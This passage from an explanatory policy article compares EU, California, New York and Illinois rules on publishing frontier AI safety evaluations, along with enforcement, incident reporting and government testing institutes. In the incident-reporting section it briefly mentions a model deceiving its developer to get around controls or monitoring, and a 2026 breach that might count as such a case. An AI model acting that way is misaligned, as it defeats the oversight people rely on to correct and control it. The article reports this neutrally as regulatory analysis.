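This condition makes some sense, since a regulator can act on a dangerous result without the public reading it. Its weakness is that the company is the first to judge whether publication is necessary. A company that thinks its model is safe can conclude that nobody needs a summary, although outsiders have good reason to check that judgement.

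California's SB 53 makes the EU condition less important in practice. A company large enough to be covered by both sets of rules has to publish a summary for California by release day, which Europeans can also read. The EU condition matters most for models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and for companies that SB 53 doesn't cover.

The Code has a separate chapter on general documentation, such as how a company built its model. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that signatories keep this documentation for at least ten years and give it to the AI Office on request. Businesses that build on the model should normally get the information they need within 14 days. The Code recommends publishing the documentation but doesn't require it.

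Unlike SB 53, the Code expects companies to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for cases such as a model that is no riskier than one already assessed. It says evaluators should have "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can query the model and receive minimal information about it. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings, train it further and read comprehensive documentation. The researchers believe these levels match three phrases in the Code, which allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

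If they are right, companies could give evaluators very different amounts of access and still satisfy the Code. They suggest the lowest level might suit a minor update and the highest a model with a sudden jump in ability. More access would improve the confidential report, but it wouldn't give the evaluator a right to publish. Under the Code, companies include evaluators' reports in the model report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so an approval right in a contract still applies.

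### Backing data that no law makes public

None of these laws requires a developer to publish item-level results, transcripts, test questions or the code it used. The three states require summaries, and the Code requires at most a high-level public description.

Illinois comes closest to a rule about data. SB 315 requires summaries of test results to be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier to collect many companies' results in one database, but it doesn't make a claim easier to verify if the file contains only an average, such as "58%".

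A law requiring developers to publish everything would expose secret test questions and dangerous material. A narrower requirement could avoid this by covering only the number of tasks, the number of attempts, the error bars and a list of which tasks the model passed, with the tasks kept anonymous. Owners of secret tests would need an exception for that list.

New York could add a requirement of this kind without passing another act. The New York State Senate authorised the office that runs the RAISE Act to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. SB 53 gives no state agency a comparable power to expand what developers must publish.

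### How the laws are enforced

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table, and the penalty depends on how serious the violation is. Members of the public can complain, but they can't use these acts to sue a developer that publishes no report.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. The maximum European fine for the same company would be about $600 million. An American company might still want to avoid a lawsuit because the publicity could cost it more than the penalty, particularly if it sells to governments or banks.

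In each state, a large developer can also face a penalty for failing to comply with its own safety framework. A voluntary promise in the framework, such as to run a certain test before release, can therefore become a legal duty. But promising more increases a company's legal risk, which gives it a reason to write a vague framework. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Outsiders can then see the change and criticise the reason.

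Outsiders may struggle to show that a company has broken its framework. Suppose the framework requires extra safeguards for a model that can both hack well and work alone for long periods. The company releases a model that hacks well without those safeguards, claiming that it can't work alone for long. To dispute this claim, a critic needs the evidence behind it, but the law requires the company to publish only a summary of that evidence.

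The European Commission has stronger powers to get evidence. Its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. They let it demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider that refuses or supplies misleading information. The Commission may request information simply to check whether a company is complying, without accusing it of a violation.

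### What the states will publish

California will publish little about individual models. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, using "anonymized and aggregated information". The attorney general must produce a similar report on disclosures from employees. New York's first annual report is due in January 2028, and Illinois must produce one by January 2029.

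There are only a few large developers, so anonymity will greatly limit what these reports can include. If only one company had a serious incident in a year, the office would have to be vague about it to avoid identifying the company. The reports could still help track how often incidents occur, once there are enough of them.

Some well-known incidents may not appear at all. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or damage on the scale of a catastrophe. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 would probably have qualified only under the fourth, and lawyers could dispute whether it met each part of that definition.

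If an incident qualifies, a developer has 15 days to report it to the authorities in California, and 72 hours under the newer laws in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public may have to wait for the annual report, unless the company publishes its own account first, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach.

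### Government institutes

Governments also learn about frontier models by testing them. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), get early access to models through voluntary agreements. When the American institute announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, it described access before and after release, joint research and feedback to the companies, but didn't promise the public a report on each model.

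In November and December 2024, the two institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. Both reports came out after the models did, so customers and researchers could learn from them, but the public couldn't use them to influence the launch.

Governments have more freedom to test and publish results on foreign models whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and concluded that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to run the tests and had no working relationship with the company to protect. It can test an unreleased American model only if the developer cooperates, so it has a relationship to protect in those cases.

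This difference could bias the public record even if every published report is accurate. A government that publishes detailed criticism of foreign models but sends its criticism of domestic ones privately to their developers will make the domestic models look better, and it has an economic interest in doing so. Outsiders could partly remedy this in DeepSeek's case by downloading the models and repeating some of the tests, but they can't do that with an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

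The institutes also depend on developers for enough time to test a model. Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic, note that the UK institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A cautious institute is less willing to publish a firm conclusion after a short test, and the developer can release the model before the institute has finished writing up its results.

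The institutes' stated standards are higher than this. UK AISI and its partners in the international network agreed that evaluators should check the quality of their results even when resources are limited, for example by analysing transcripts. They thought report templates would help but couldn't agree on how flexible the templates should be. UK AISI took on turning these points into more detailed guidance in 2026. Such guidance can improve the reports governments choose to publish, but it doesn't oblige them to publish any.

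An agreement with the US government could limit what a developer has to publish. California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal testing contract required a developer to keep certain results secret, the developer could argue that SB 53 no longer required it to publish a summary of them.
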